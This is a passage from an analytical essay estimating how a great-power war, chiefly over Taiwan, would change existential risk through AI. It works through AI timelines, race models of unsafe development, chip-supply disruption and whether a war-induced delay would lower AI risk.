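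|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 9% | 76% |
| 6% | 9% | 26% |
| 14% | 9% | 16% |

A war that raised AI risk from 9% to 16% seems possible. To raise it to 76%, a war would have to make catastrophe likely almost regardless of what anyone did afterwards. So if AI is only a year or so away, it is hard to see how wars before it arrives could add a full percentage point to existential risk. Most of that increase would have to come from the fear of war, or from fighting during and after AI's arrival.

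Short timelines therefore give mixed support to the claim that war matters mostly through AI. They make it more urgent to deal with any effects rivalry is already having on AI development, but they leave little time for a war to happen and then change how people build AI. If AI arrives in four years, about four-fifths of the chance of a war between now and 2050 falls after its arrival.

#### Using a whole timeline

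A single arrival date hides much of the chance that war comes first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI is one year away, 20% that it is 14 years away and 20% that it is 34 years away. The median is one year, which on its own would suggest a 1.5% chance of an earlier war. Weighting all three dates gives a different answer:

(60% × 1.5%) + (20% × 19%) + (20% × 40%) = about 13%

More than nine-tenths of that 13% comes from the two later dates. Even someone who thinks AI will probably arrive next year should therefore include the chance that a war comes first, mainly because AI could arrive later than they expect. If a war's influence fades after ten years, the total is about 6.5%, still more than four times the figure for the median date.

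#### What a constant yearly rate ignores

The 1.5% depends on a contested guess about how likely war is. 80,000 Hours considers any chance from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades. Spread over the same 27 years, that range implies a 5% to 30% chance of war within 14 years. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a direct great-power conflict this century at 23.5%, which as a yearly rate is close to the bottom of the range.

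The risk of war is also unlikely to stay constant. 80,000 Hours notes that it changes over time and that one year's risk is not independent of the next. A crisis can make war more likely for several years. AI progress may also cause a war, which would make short timelines more dangerous than the table suggests.

Taiwan is the clearest reason to think that the next few years could be worse than average. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post from around the start of 2026, cites China's military build-up, landing exercises and construction of special invasion barges. Some people also believe China hopes to be ready to attack by 2027, its army's centenary. The post says that readiness does not mean China will attack, but suggests its leaders may see an opportunity to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country.

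At the time, traders on the prediction site Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author considered the first figure a little high and had bet against it. An invasion would become a great-power war only if another great power, most likely the United States, joined the fighting. If the chance of that were 50%, a 37% chance of invasion would mean about an 18% chance of war from this cause alone, roughly three times the table's 6% for the next four years. If the chance of invasion were half the market's figure, the chance of war would still be about 9%.

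Anyone who keeps the 6% must therefore believe that China is much less likely to invade than those traders thought, or that the United States would probably stay out. Both beliefs are defensible, but the constant rate doesn't show that the estimate depends on one of them.

### How AI forecasts treat war

Forecasters who predict when AI will arrive usually say little about war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that when they do include a conflict between the United States and China, they tend to make it about AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States has gained an advantage in computing power. In another scenario, China blockades the island as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects.

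The author thinks China could well act earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI. Xi Jinping may want to take Taiwan during his lifetime, and could decide to do so before he or the American government takes the prospect of human-level AI seriously. The argument seemed more relevant in early 2026 than a year earlier, because several forecasters had moved their expected dates for human-level AI into the 2030s.

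Kokotajlo replied in the comments that this gave a misleading picture of his group's forecasts. The author accepted that a median in the early 2030s leaves half the probability on earlier dates, and added a note that people confident of rapid progress before 2030 should give the argument less weight. The November 2026 revisions put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which weakens the argument further for anyone who accepts them but leaves it as strong as before for someone who shares Erdil's view.

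The author advised forecasters to state openly when they leave out events such as war, and ideally to estimate how likely those events are. The AI Futures Project has since done part of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group explains that its earlier documents had implied an adjustment for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but that its members had not thought much about this and some had assumed the opposite. Its forecasts now describe what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible, but do not give the probability that a war will prevent this.

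At the other extreme, one forecast put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at less than 1% and included avoiding war among the conditions for its arrival. It assumed that an invasion of Taiwan would typically delay AI by several years because advanced chips would be lost. Its writers later explained that if AI would otherwise have arrived in the last five or ten years before 2043, such a delay has roughly an even chance of pushing it past that date.

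At 1.5% a year, the chance of a great-power war in the 17 years to 2043 is about 23%, and applying that even chance halves it to about 11%. A forecaster who gave AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2043 in a world without war would therefore lower that estimate to roughly 71%. This probably overstates the correction, because some great-power wars would not damage Taiwan's factories and others would come too late to matter. For a forecaster who expects AI in 2027, the correction is close to zero.

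War is thus far too small a factor to explain why one forecast gives less than 1% by 2043 and another puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The forecasts differ almost entirely on the technology, so the risk of war alone cannot justify the longer timeline.

A forecast that leaves war out is the more useful starting point for estimating war's contribution. The estimate compares a world without great-power war to the world as it is, and each needs its own AI timeline. If the timeline for the world without war already includes delays from war, the comparison will miss part of war's effect. The timeline for the world as it is requires forecasts of how AI would develop after a war breaks out. The Taiwan post also calls for such forecasts and notes that the existing discussions were more than two years old.

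The AI Futures Project's forecasts only roughly apply to a world without war, because they are for development "as fast as is technically feasible," without regulation or agreed pauses. Governments that had no reason to fear a war might find it easier to agree on such limits, so AI could arrive later than these forecasts suggest, even with every chip factory intact.

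## Estimating how war and rivalry make AI development less safe

A war before the arrival of transformative AI raises AI risk only if it makes people build AI less safely. Estimating this effect means comparing two numbers:

effect of war = AI risk if the war happens − AI risk if it does not

The cases with and without a war should differ only in the war and its consequences. Suppose a sudden breakthrough makes AI more dangerous and also frightens a rival into attacking. AI risk will be higher in futures with a war than in those without one, but the breakthrough will account for part of the difference.

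Estimating the effect of rivalry requires a separate comparison, between today's hostility and a secure peace. If AI is four years away, the constant yearly rate used earlier gives a 6% chance that a great-power war comes first. Suppose, relative to a secure peace, such a war would raise AI risk by ten percentage points, and fear of war without a war would raise it by one.

war: 6% × 10 points = 0.6 points

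fear of war alone: 94% × 1 point = 0.94 points

On these numbers, a slight loss of caution under rivalry adds more risk than a severe loss of caution in wartime.

### How development becomes less safe

The simplest way war could make AI development less safe is by leaving developers less time for testing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that gain safety knowledge each month, which makes every later system less dangerous. A company that reaches a given level of capability sooner therefore knows less about safety when it gets there. A government that wants a system in time for the next offensive would give companies fewer months to learn.

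Military control also tends to bring secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research. Each may hold back as long as it can see that the other is doing the same. This restraint is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

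A third mechanism is a shift of resources from safety to capability. Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, reached 0.4% of the country's GDP in 1944. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance as the bomb came to look achievable. In an AI company, the scarce resource is computing power, which safety research, capability research and paying customers all share.

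A side that fears losing may also deploy a system it has not finished testing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to use it or wait. A state far behind its rival has little to gain from taking risks. A capable state that is only somewhat behind a bitter enemy is more dangerous, because cutting corners gives it a real chance of winning.

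There is a little experimental support for the idea that rivalry makes AI development less safe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

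But the experiment was not designed to test those patterns. Its results did not support either of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one of their two fullest models but not in the other. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides, so governments might be more careful than these players.

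Finally, war can end agreements between states or prevent new ones. 80,000 Hours gives two examples from 2022. China left climate talks with the United States in protest at American diplomacy over Taiwan, and Russia's delegation reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention after the invasion of Ukraine. Great powers were not fighting each other directly in either case. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that rivals might keep without anyone to enforce it, in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Two countries at war seem unlikely to share discoveries in this way.

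How much cooperation on AI safety a war could destroy depends on what states have already agreed. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), the American president turned down such calls in October 2026 despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. If war broke out soon, it might therefore mainly prevent agreements that the two countries would have reached later.

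### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that is the best-known attempt to combine several of these mechanisms in one calculation. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

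A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

Suppose two countries know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for country A and 0.6 for country B, and that enmity is 0.5. If A chooses safety level *s*, B can overtake it only by going just below *s* − 0.2. B's payoff from doing so is about *s* − 0.2, since that is its chance of success. If B lets A win, its payoff is *s* × (1 − 0.5). B is indifferent between the two when

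*s* − 0.2 = 0.5 × *s*, so *s* = 0.4

A settles on a safety level of 0.4, because if it were any safer, B would gain by undercutting it. A then wins the race and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.2, A could be completely safe and still win, while an enmity of 1 would raise the chance of disaster to 80%.

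The gap will not always be 0.2. If µ is 1 and there are *n* teams, the average chance of disaster over all possible gaps is

1 − [1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹] / [*e* × (*n* + 1)]

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

These percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on µ, which sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ were 2, the danger with two teams and an enmity of 1 would be 42% instead of 67%.

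A war would almost certainly raise enmity. If it raised enmity between two national projects from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would go up by 25 percentage points. The chance might go higher if enmity exceeded 1, at which point a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this case, but a government facing conquest could come close to that view.

A war could also reduce the number of teams, since governments might merge competing companies into national projects. Going from five teams at an enmity of 0.5 to two teams at an enmity of 1 would leave the danger unchanged at 67%. If enmity between the five teams had been only 0.2, the danger would rise from 39% to 67%. In this model, how much danger a war adds, if any, therefore depends on the number of teams and the enmity between them before and after it.

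Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the danger in that case is zero. But wartime secrecy hides a project's capability only from its enemies. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger is 56%, compared with 42% when each team knows both capabilities. At an enmity of 1, the danger is 67% in both of these cases.

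### Luck, trust and the fear of disaster

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a state with a lower score sometimes wins. Cutting corners then improves a state's chances less, and races are usually safer. They also found that open information about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless small leads almost guarantee victory. Wartime secrecy would therefore tend to add danger when the outcome depends largely on luck, but could reduce it when a small lead is nearly decisive.

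Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that if the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides put less effort into safety, because each controls only part of the shared risk. This may well be true of AI, since rival companies train and use powerful systems at the same time.

Whether competitors race also depends on how dangerous they believe AI to be. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two firms race if the risk of disaster is low enough and hold back if it is high enough, because a disaster would end both their profits. In between, either outcome is possible. War might make the most difference in this middle range, where restraint depends on what each side expects of the other. It might matter less outside that range, since governments that saw little danger in AI would race even in peacetime, and governments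 that were sure it would kill them might hold back even while fighting.

War's share of AI risk could rise and then fall as AI becomes more dangerous, which is a problem for the simple formula that sets the share at a tenth whatever the level of risk. Decisions to race depend on the danger that decision-makers perceive, so a government that wrongly thought AI was safe could race even when the true risk was high.

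*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model about trust. Each firm would stop if it expected the other to stop, but suspects that its rival may be a reckless type that never will. When this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium has both firms racing until disaster strikes. Disaster is certain partly because the model is simple, with firms able to race forever and a danger that never runs out. More usefully, the model shows that two sides that both want to stop can fail to do so because they distrust each other, and war severely damages trust.

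### Weapons programmes in wartime and the Cold War

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for building a dangerous new technology out of fear that an enemy would build it first. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged the government to delay the work to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team concluded that ignition was very improbable, but some members kept worrying until the first test in July 1945.

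Once a bomb seemed within reach, American scientists started to hide their results and press on without checking some necessary calculations. They mainly feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein, who had helped alert the American government to that possibility, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

But the test went ahead even though Germany had surrendered two months earlier. The war against Japan was still going on, and by then the project had enormous momentum of its own. The physicists also believed that the remaining risk was tiny. The case therefore shows that a wartime government will accept a very small chance of ending the world, but not that it would accept a chance of one in ten.

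The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that rivalry can make dangerous research less safe even without a war. The Soviet Union ran the programme in closed cities left off most maps, and pathogens escaped from its laboratories more than once. 80,000 Hours reports that these accidents killed dozens of people and could have started a pandemic. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said the possibility of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety.

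Fear of a rival can also rest on a mistake. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds of them, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

These cases make it plausible that governments would cut corners on AI, but an estimator can't infer from them how often or by how much. Researchers remember them because something dangerous happened, and a programme that kept to its safety rules throughout a war would attract less attention.

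### Military pressure on AI development today

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, applied lessons from such programmes to AI in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security. He argued that military superiority is not the same as security, because a stronger arsenal may deter an attack but can't prevent accidents, and complex new technologies make accidents more likely. He expected the American military to lose control of some of what it creates, and thought that keeping people "in the loop" would help little. He therefore wanted the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents too, which is much harder during a war.

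Paul Scharre, who works at the same think tank, disputed that countries were already in an arms race. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warned that believing in a race could still lead competitors to skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems. In late 2025 Scharre put AI at barely 1% of the US defence budget, not much above the 0.7% that Clare cited for 2020. By that measure there is still no arms race. But spending may be a poor measure of caution, because developers can skip tests without spending more.

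Official attitudes have changed more than one would expect from Scharre's figure. The Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies reports that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Hegseth called military AI a race in which speed wins, and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He came close to openly stating the trade-off in the race model, at a time when the US was not at war with another great power.

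Hegseth, however, was talking about how quickly the military adopts AI, not how carefully companies build it. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), points out that the leading AI companies are in business for profit and are not building weapons. A careless military deployment could kill many people without leading to a permanent loss of control over AI. Hegseth's policy would raise AI risk by much only if it changed how companies train and test their most capable systems, for instance because the military became too important a customer to keep waiting.

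Rivalry with China also affects how the United States regulates AI companies. Lawfare reports that Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI, and that Senator Ted Cruz has cited the race to argue against burdening developers with regulation. It is hard to tell how much the rivalry matters, because politicians who dislike regulation would probably oppose it anyway, and China may just be their most persuasive argument.

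On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. If a war broke out, the government could drop it without repealing a law.

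### Whether commercial racing leaves war anything to add

War and rivalry would have less effect on AI safety if companies were already about as careless as they can be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, a pressure that would exist even without war or military rivalry.

Gan's model illustrates how much rivalry could raise the risk from AI. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they put into capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to about 4%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario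 by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25%.

Gan's equations can give a rough estimate of what a war might add, although Gan does not model one. In the race, the companies put half of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and customers use the rest. The table shows what would happen if a wartime government changed these shares. The last two columns start from the two ends of Gan's range.

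| Use of computing power | Length of the period | Catastrophe (high case) | Catastrophe (low case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the commercial race | 18 months | 75% | 25% |
| Capability research takes everything that customers were using | 14.6 months | 81% | 29% |
| Safety research gets nothing, and capability research stays at half | 18 months | 94% | 43% |
| Capability research gets everything | 14.4 months | 95% | 46% |

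Moving all the chips that serve customers to research saves only about three months, because in this model doubling the pace of research takes four times as much computing power. Commercial racing has therefore left little room to speed up development, but safety work could still be cut. Ending dedicated safety research halves the rate at which companies learn to make AI safe, which adds about 19 percentage points to the risk in both cases.

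That result depends on Gan's assumption that half of all safety learning needs no computing power of its own. If nearly all safety learning came from ordinary development work, cutting the safety budget would do much less harm. Militaries also have a reason to protect some safety research even in wartime, because they want systems that obey orders.

The argument that war adds little risk also depends on companies continuing to race in a secure peace. Suppose instead that peace between the great powers made a binding common rule ten percentage points more likely.

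10% × (75% − 4%) = about 7 points

This is a little under a tenth of the 75% risk, close to the fraction in the simplest reading of Ord's estimate. Fierce commercial racing can make peace more valuable because an agreement would have more risk to prevent.

Such an agreement has some support. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other American AI companies soon backed the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. It is much less clear whether governments would agree if they did not fear each other, and the companies' commercial interests would still give them reason not to slow down.

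War could make development safer in some respects. A government that took over its country's AI projects could end the race among domestic companies and protect their work from theft, which would make it harder for a reckless rival to catch up. Secrecy can also prevent a race from starting. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to follow. When the Soviet Union publicly launched its first satellite, the United States immediately sped up its own programme. But competition over AI is already open, so it is too late to hide the race.

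### Evidence for a large or a small effect

For someone who puts AI risk at 10% and expects AI in four years, a small effect might mean that war adds one percentage point to AI risk and fear of war adds 0.1. With a large effect, war might add ten points and fear of war two. If there is a 6% chance that war comes before AI, the small effect contributes about 0.15 percentage points of existential risk and the large one about 2.5. The range is wide because no one has measured the effect directly, but several kinds of evidence could narrow it.

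The most useful evidence of how much military rivalry makes AI development less safe would be records of decisions in which a company or government overruled a safety objection. The effect is probably large if the people involved usually cited a foreign military rival, and probably small if they usually cited a competitor's product launch or the need to please investors. Public speeches are weaker evidence, since officials have reasons to exaggerate foreign threats.

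Researchers could also check whether companies test new systems for less time after a crisis between the United States and China than before it. They would have to allow for commercial deadlines, which may fall at the same time. No change after several serious crises would be evidence against a large effect of rivalry, though weaker evidence about the effect of open war.

The estimate also depends on the terms on which militaries buy AI. If contracts let a company refuse to deliver an unsafe system, some caution might survive a war. War would probably reduce safety more if a government could use emergency powers to override such a refusal or to take computing power away from safety research.

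The estimate also depends on how close the race is. Most of these models predict the greatest danger when a Chinese project is slightly behind the American one and both governments are convinced that a small lead would decide the outcome. If one side were years ahead, the leader could be more cautious and the other side would have less to gain from taking risks. If the United States and China signed a working agreement to limit AI development, the estimated effect of war should go up, because a war could destroy that agreement.

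## Whether war would delay AI, and whether delay lowers risk

A war that made AI developers less careful might also leave them short of chips. If the shortage delayed transformative AI, safety researchers would have more time to prepare, and the war might lower AI risk overall. This delay is the step in the estimate most likely to change war's contribution through AI from an increase in existential risk to a decrease.

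### How much AI depends on Taiwan

Developers train and run AI systems on specialised chips, and Lawfare reports that factories in Taiwan make virtually all of the leading ones. Most come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips that other companies design. Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips of every kind, according to Tom's Hardware.

Bombing could destroy TSMC's plants in Taiwan, and a blockade could cut them off from customers and suppliers. China might also capture them intact, but would struggle to run them. PC Gamer's *An invasion of Taiwan would shut down global chip production* quotes Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, as saying "nobody can control TSMC by force". Liu explained that the plants rely on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software.

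Taiwanese staff could also disable the plants. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, describe how engineers might contaminate the mirrors inside the machines that print the circuits, or tamper with the plates that carry the circuit patterns. They find this more credible than a threat to blow up the plants, which would wreck Taiwan's own economy and probably wouldn't deter China. They also doubt that Taiwan could evacuate the right people from a workforce of about 73,000 in time.

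Almost all of these possibilities would stop the supply of chips at first, but for different lengths of time. Production could resume fairly soon after a blockade that left the machines and staff unharmed, while bombing or sabotage would require rebuilding.

TSMC has a plant in Arizona and has been building others in Japan and Germany, while Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips. In Fortune (2023), before the Arizona plant started production, the analyst Paul Triolo expected it to provide only a small, single-digit percentage of TSMC's capacity. Even a few per cent could matter a great deal to AI if the American government reserved it for AI chips and made phone makers wait.

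### How long the shortage would last

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two very different guesses. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other, from 2022, is that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

The 20-month guess covers only the time to match TSMC's technology, so full recovery would probably take longer. A competitor that matched TSMC's best process in a single plant would still have to build many more plants to replace the lost volume. The guess also depends on suppliers continuing to deliver machines during a war, and on engineers outside Taiwan quickly learning what TSMC's staff know from experience.

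The 15-year guess, by contrast, is probably too long. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the world's chipmaking capacity at just over 60%, which leaves nearly 40% elsewhere. Production could fall to the level of the early 2000s only if most of those other plants stopped too. They might stop for a time, because many of them use Taiwanese materials and parts, but 15 years is long enough to find new suppliers. The guess also covers microprocessors in general, while governments at war would prioritize the chips they considered most important.

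A severe AI chip shortage lasting two to five years seems more plausible than either guess, though nobody has modelled it in detail. A commenter on the Taiwan post thought the United States had made its chip supply safer since 2022. If the Arizona plant and its suppliers keep growing, a war in 2032 would cause a shorter shortage than a war next year.

### What the installed chips would still allow

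If chip production halted, data centres could keep using the chips they already have. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) assumes that the world's production of computing power grows by a factor of 2.25 each year. If the installed total grows at the same rate, more than half of it is always less than a year old. After two years without new chips, developers would still have all the computing power they started with, but only a fifth of what they would otherwise have had.

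Companies could make up some of the difference by shifting computing power from customers to capability research. In Gan's model, capability research uses half of their computing power and serving customers uses 45%. Shifting the customers' whole share would nearly double the computing power for research, equivalent to about nine months of growth at that rate. Companies could do this only once, and they would give up most of their income.

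*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to estimate how much AI progress would continue if computing power grew more slowly. It measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms, and researchers need computing power for the experiments that improve algorithms. If computing power grows half as fast in this model, task length also grows half as fast.

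If computing power stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Suppose that algorithmic progress takes six months to adjust halfway to a change in computing power, and that algorithms normally account for half of all progress. By the model's equations, two years without growth in computing power would then produce roughly one normal year's improvement in algorithms and no gains from larger training runs. That equals half a year of normal progress, so AI would arrive about 18 months late.

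Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of AI systems. The systems within each family were trained with the same methods but differed in size. Task length rose with computing power roughly as the model predicts over a roughly 10,000-fold range, though they do not consider this decisive. A bigger uncertainty is their assumption that progress in algorithms depends on computing power and not on the amount of research labour. That assumption rules out a rapid takeoff in which AI systems improve their own software on existing chips.

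Such a takeoff is close to what the AI Futures Project expects. The group's November 2026 update forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. If that forecast is right, the chips for it may already be in place, and a war next year might delay transformative AI by only a few months. If AI is 34 years away, the industry would have decades to recover from a war in the early 2030s, and AI might arrive no later than it would have without the war. War could delay AI most on timelines between these two.

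The installed chips might not survive the war either. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that during the fighting, leaders could decide that AI is decisive. They might then attack data centres as well as chip plants, and start secret projects with little room for safety research. The attacks would lengthen the delay, but the secret projects would make it less useful for reducing risk.

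### Whether more time lowers AI risk

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, weighed the benefits of delaying superintelligent AI against the costs. The risk from dangers such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war accumulates the longer humanity is exposed to them, whereas most of the danger from superintelligence comes when someone first creates it. Delay gives researchers more time to make that moment safer. But it also prolongs exposure to the other dangers, which a superintelligence that shared human values could protect people from.

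McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, the dangers that build up steadily add only about 0.003 points a year. His estimates for other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, are higher, at about 8% over a century, or 0.08 points a year if the risk is spread evenly. A year's delay would still remove more than ten times as much risk as it added.

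That conclusion relies on steady progress in safety research. One commenter said they would be very surprised if reducing the risk from 50% to 49% took about as long as reducing it from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that more researchers might offset the increasing difficulty, but also added a curve to the analysis in which risk falls more slowly as it gets lower.

How AI risk falls with each year of research can change the answer for people who think AI is fairly safe. Suppose each year of research removes 2% of the remaining AI risk. When that risk is 50%, the reduction is one percentage point a year, the same as McAleese's, but it is much smaller when the risk is low.

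| AI risk | Change in AI risk from a year's delay | Change in other risks | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 points | +0.09 points | −0.91 points |
| 10% | −0.20 points | +0.09 points | −0.11 points |
| 3% | −0.06 points | +0.09 points | +0.03 points |
| 0.38% | −0.01 points | +0.09 points | +0.08 points |

Delay is worthwhile only if AI risk exceeds a threshold of just over 4%, which lies between the 2022 experts' estimate for extinction and Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe. The same commenter also questioned whether a well-behaved superintelligence would remove all other dangers. If it removed only half of them, delaying it would mean giving up less protection, and the threshold would fall to about 2%.

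This complicates the claim that war matters more if AI is dangerous. A high AI risk makes wartime carelessness more dangerous, but it also makes extra time more valuable. Someone who thinks AI is nearly harmless should expect both effects to be small.

#### A delay that helps and a delay that does not

McAleese's rate applies to peacetime research. A war could take chips away from everyone, including safety researchers, and secrecy could stop those researchers from sharing results. The table below compares two scenarios with a two-year delay, both starting from Ord's AI risk of 10%. In the first, research lowers AI risk by one percentage point a year, as McAleese assumes. In the second, research is a fifth as productive, the other dangers are twice as high, and the race is closer once chip production recovers.

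| | Delay that lowers risk | Delay that raises risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | −2.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Longer exposure to other dangers | +0.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Closer race afterwards | 0 | +1.0 points |
| Net change | −1.8 points | +0.9 points |

Without the closer race, the second delay would leave total risk almost unchanged. The numbers are invented, but they show that multiplying the length of a delay by a peacetime rate of progress isn't enough to estimate the delay's effect on risk.

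The timing of a delay also matters. McAleese argues that safety research becomes more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can be more confident they are studying the right kind of system. A two-year halt just before transformative AI would therefore help more than one a decade earlier, if safety researchers still had enough chips to run experiments on the most advanced systems.

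The extra time might also end abruptly. With few new chips, developers would have strong reasons to improve their algorithms. Once the chip plants reopened, developers could run those better algorithms on rapidly growing computing power, and progress might for a time be faster than before the war. Safety researchers would then lose some of the time they had gained, at the stage when they needed it most.

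### Who would lead after the war

McGuire and Ottinger left chip supply out of their calculation and mentioned it only in a footnote. Several commenters on their forecast thought the effect on chip supply was the most important effect of an invasion. One suspected that it "probably swamps everything else in its magnitude", but was unsure about its direction. Another expected the loss of Taiwan's plants to delay AI by a couple of years, and thought the delay would help. But this commenter also guessed that China would have a larger share of advanced chips after the industry recovered, which would make the race closer and the world more dangerous.

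The first commenter's view about size is plausible. At McAleese's rate, a two-year delay would lower AI risk by two percentage points. McGuire and Ottinger estimate that the loss of cooperation after an invasion would add about 0.6 percentage points to the combined risk from AI and biological weapons. The two numbers measure different outcomes, but even a modestly useful delay could matter as much as the loss of cooperation.

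The race model from the previous section shows why the balance of chips matters. With a capability gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. With enmity unchanged, a war that narrowed the gap to 0.1 would raise that chance to 80%, while one that widened it to 0.3 would lower the chance to 40%.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates an invasion using two fictional companies from the *AI 2027* scenario, one American and one Chinese. The American company starts with about nine times as much computing power, but the invasion cuts its supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. In one version, China also steals an American model, and an invasion in March 2026 shrinks the American lead to three months, while one in November shrinks it to eight. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the American company slows down to make its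 AI safer, but a three-month lead would be too short for that.

Both dates have passed, but the mechanism could apply to a later war. The simulation's main weakness is that it cuts only the American supply. The Chinese company's computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, even though the post says both countries would have to rely on their own factories.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage over China. China also gets many of its AI chips from Taiwan, and its own chips are not yet very competitive. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, while keeping the Arizona plant and Intel's factories. But Chinese factories might be disrupted less than Taiwanese ones, so the balance would depend on how quickly each country could expand production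 at home.

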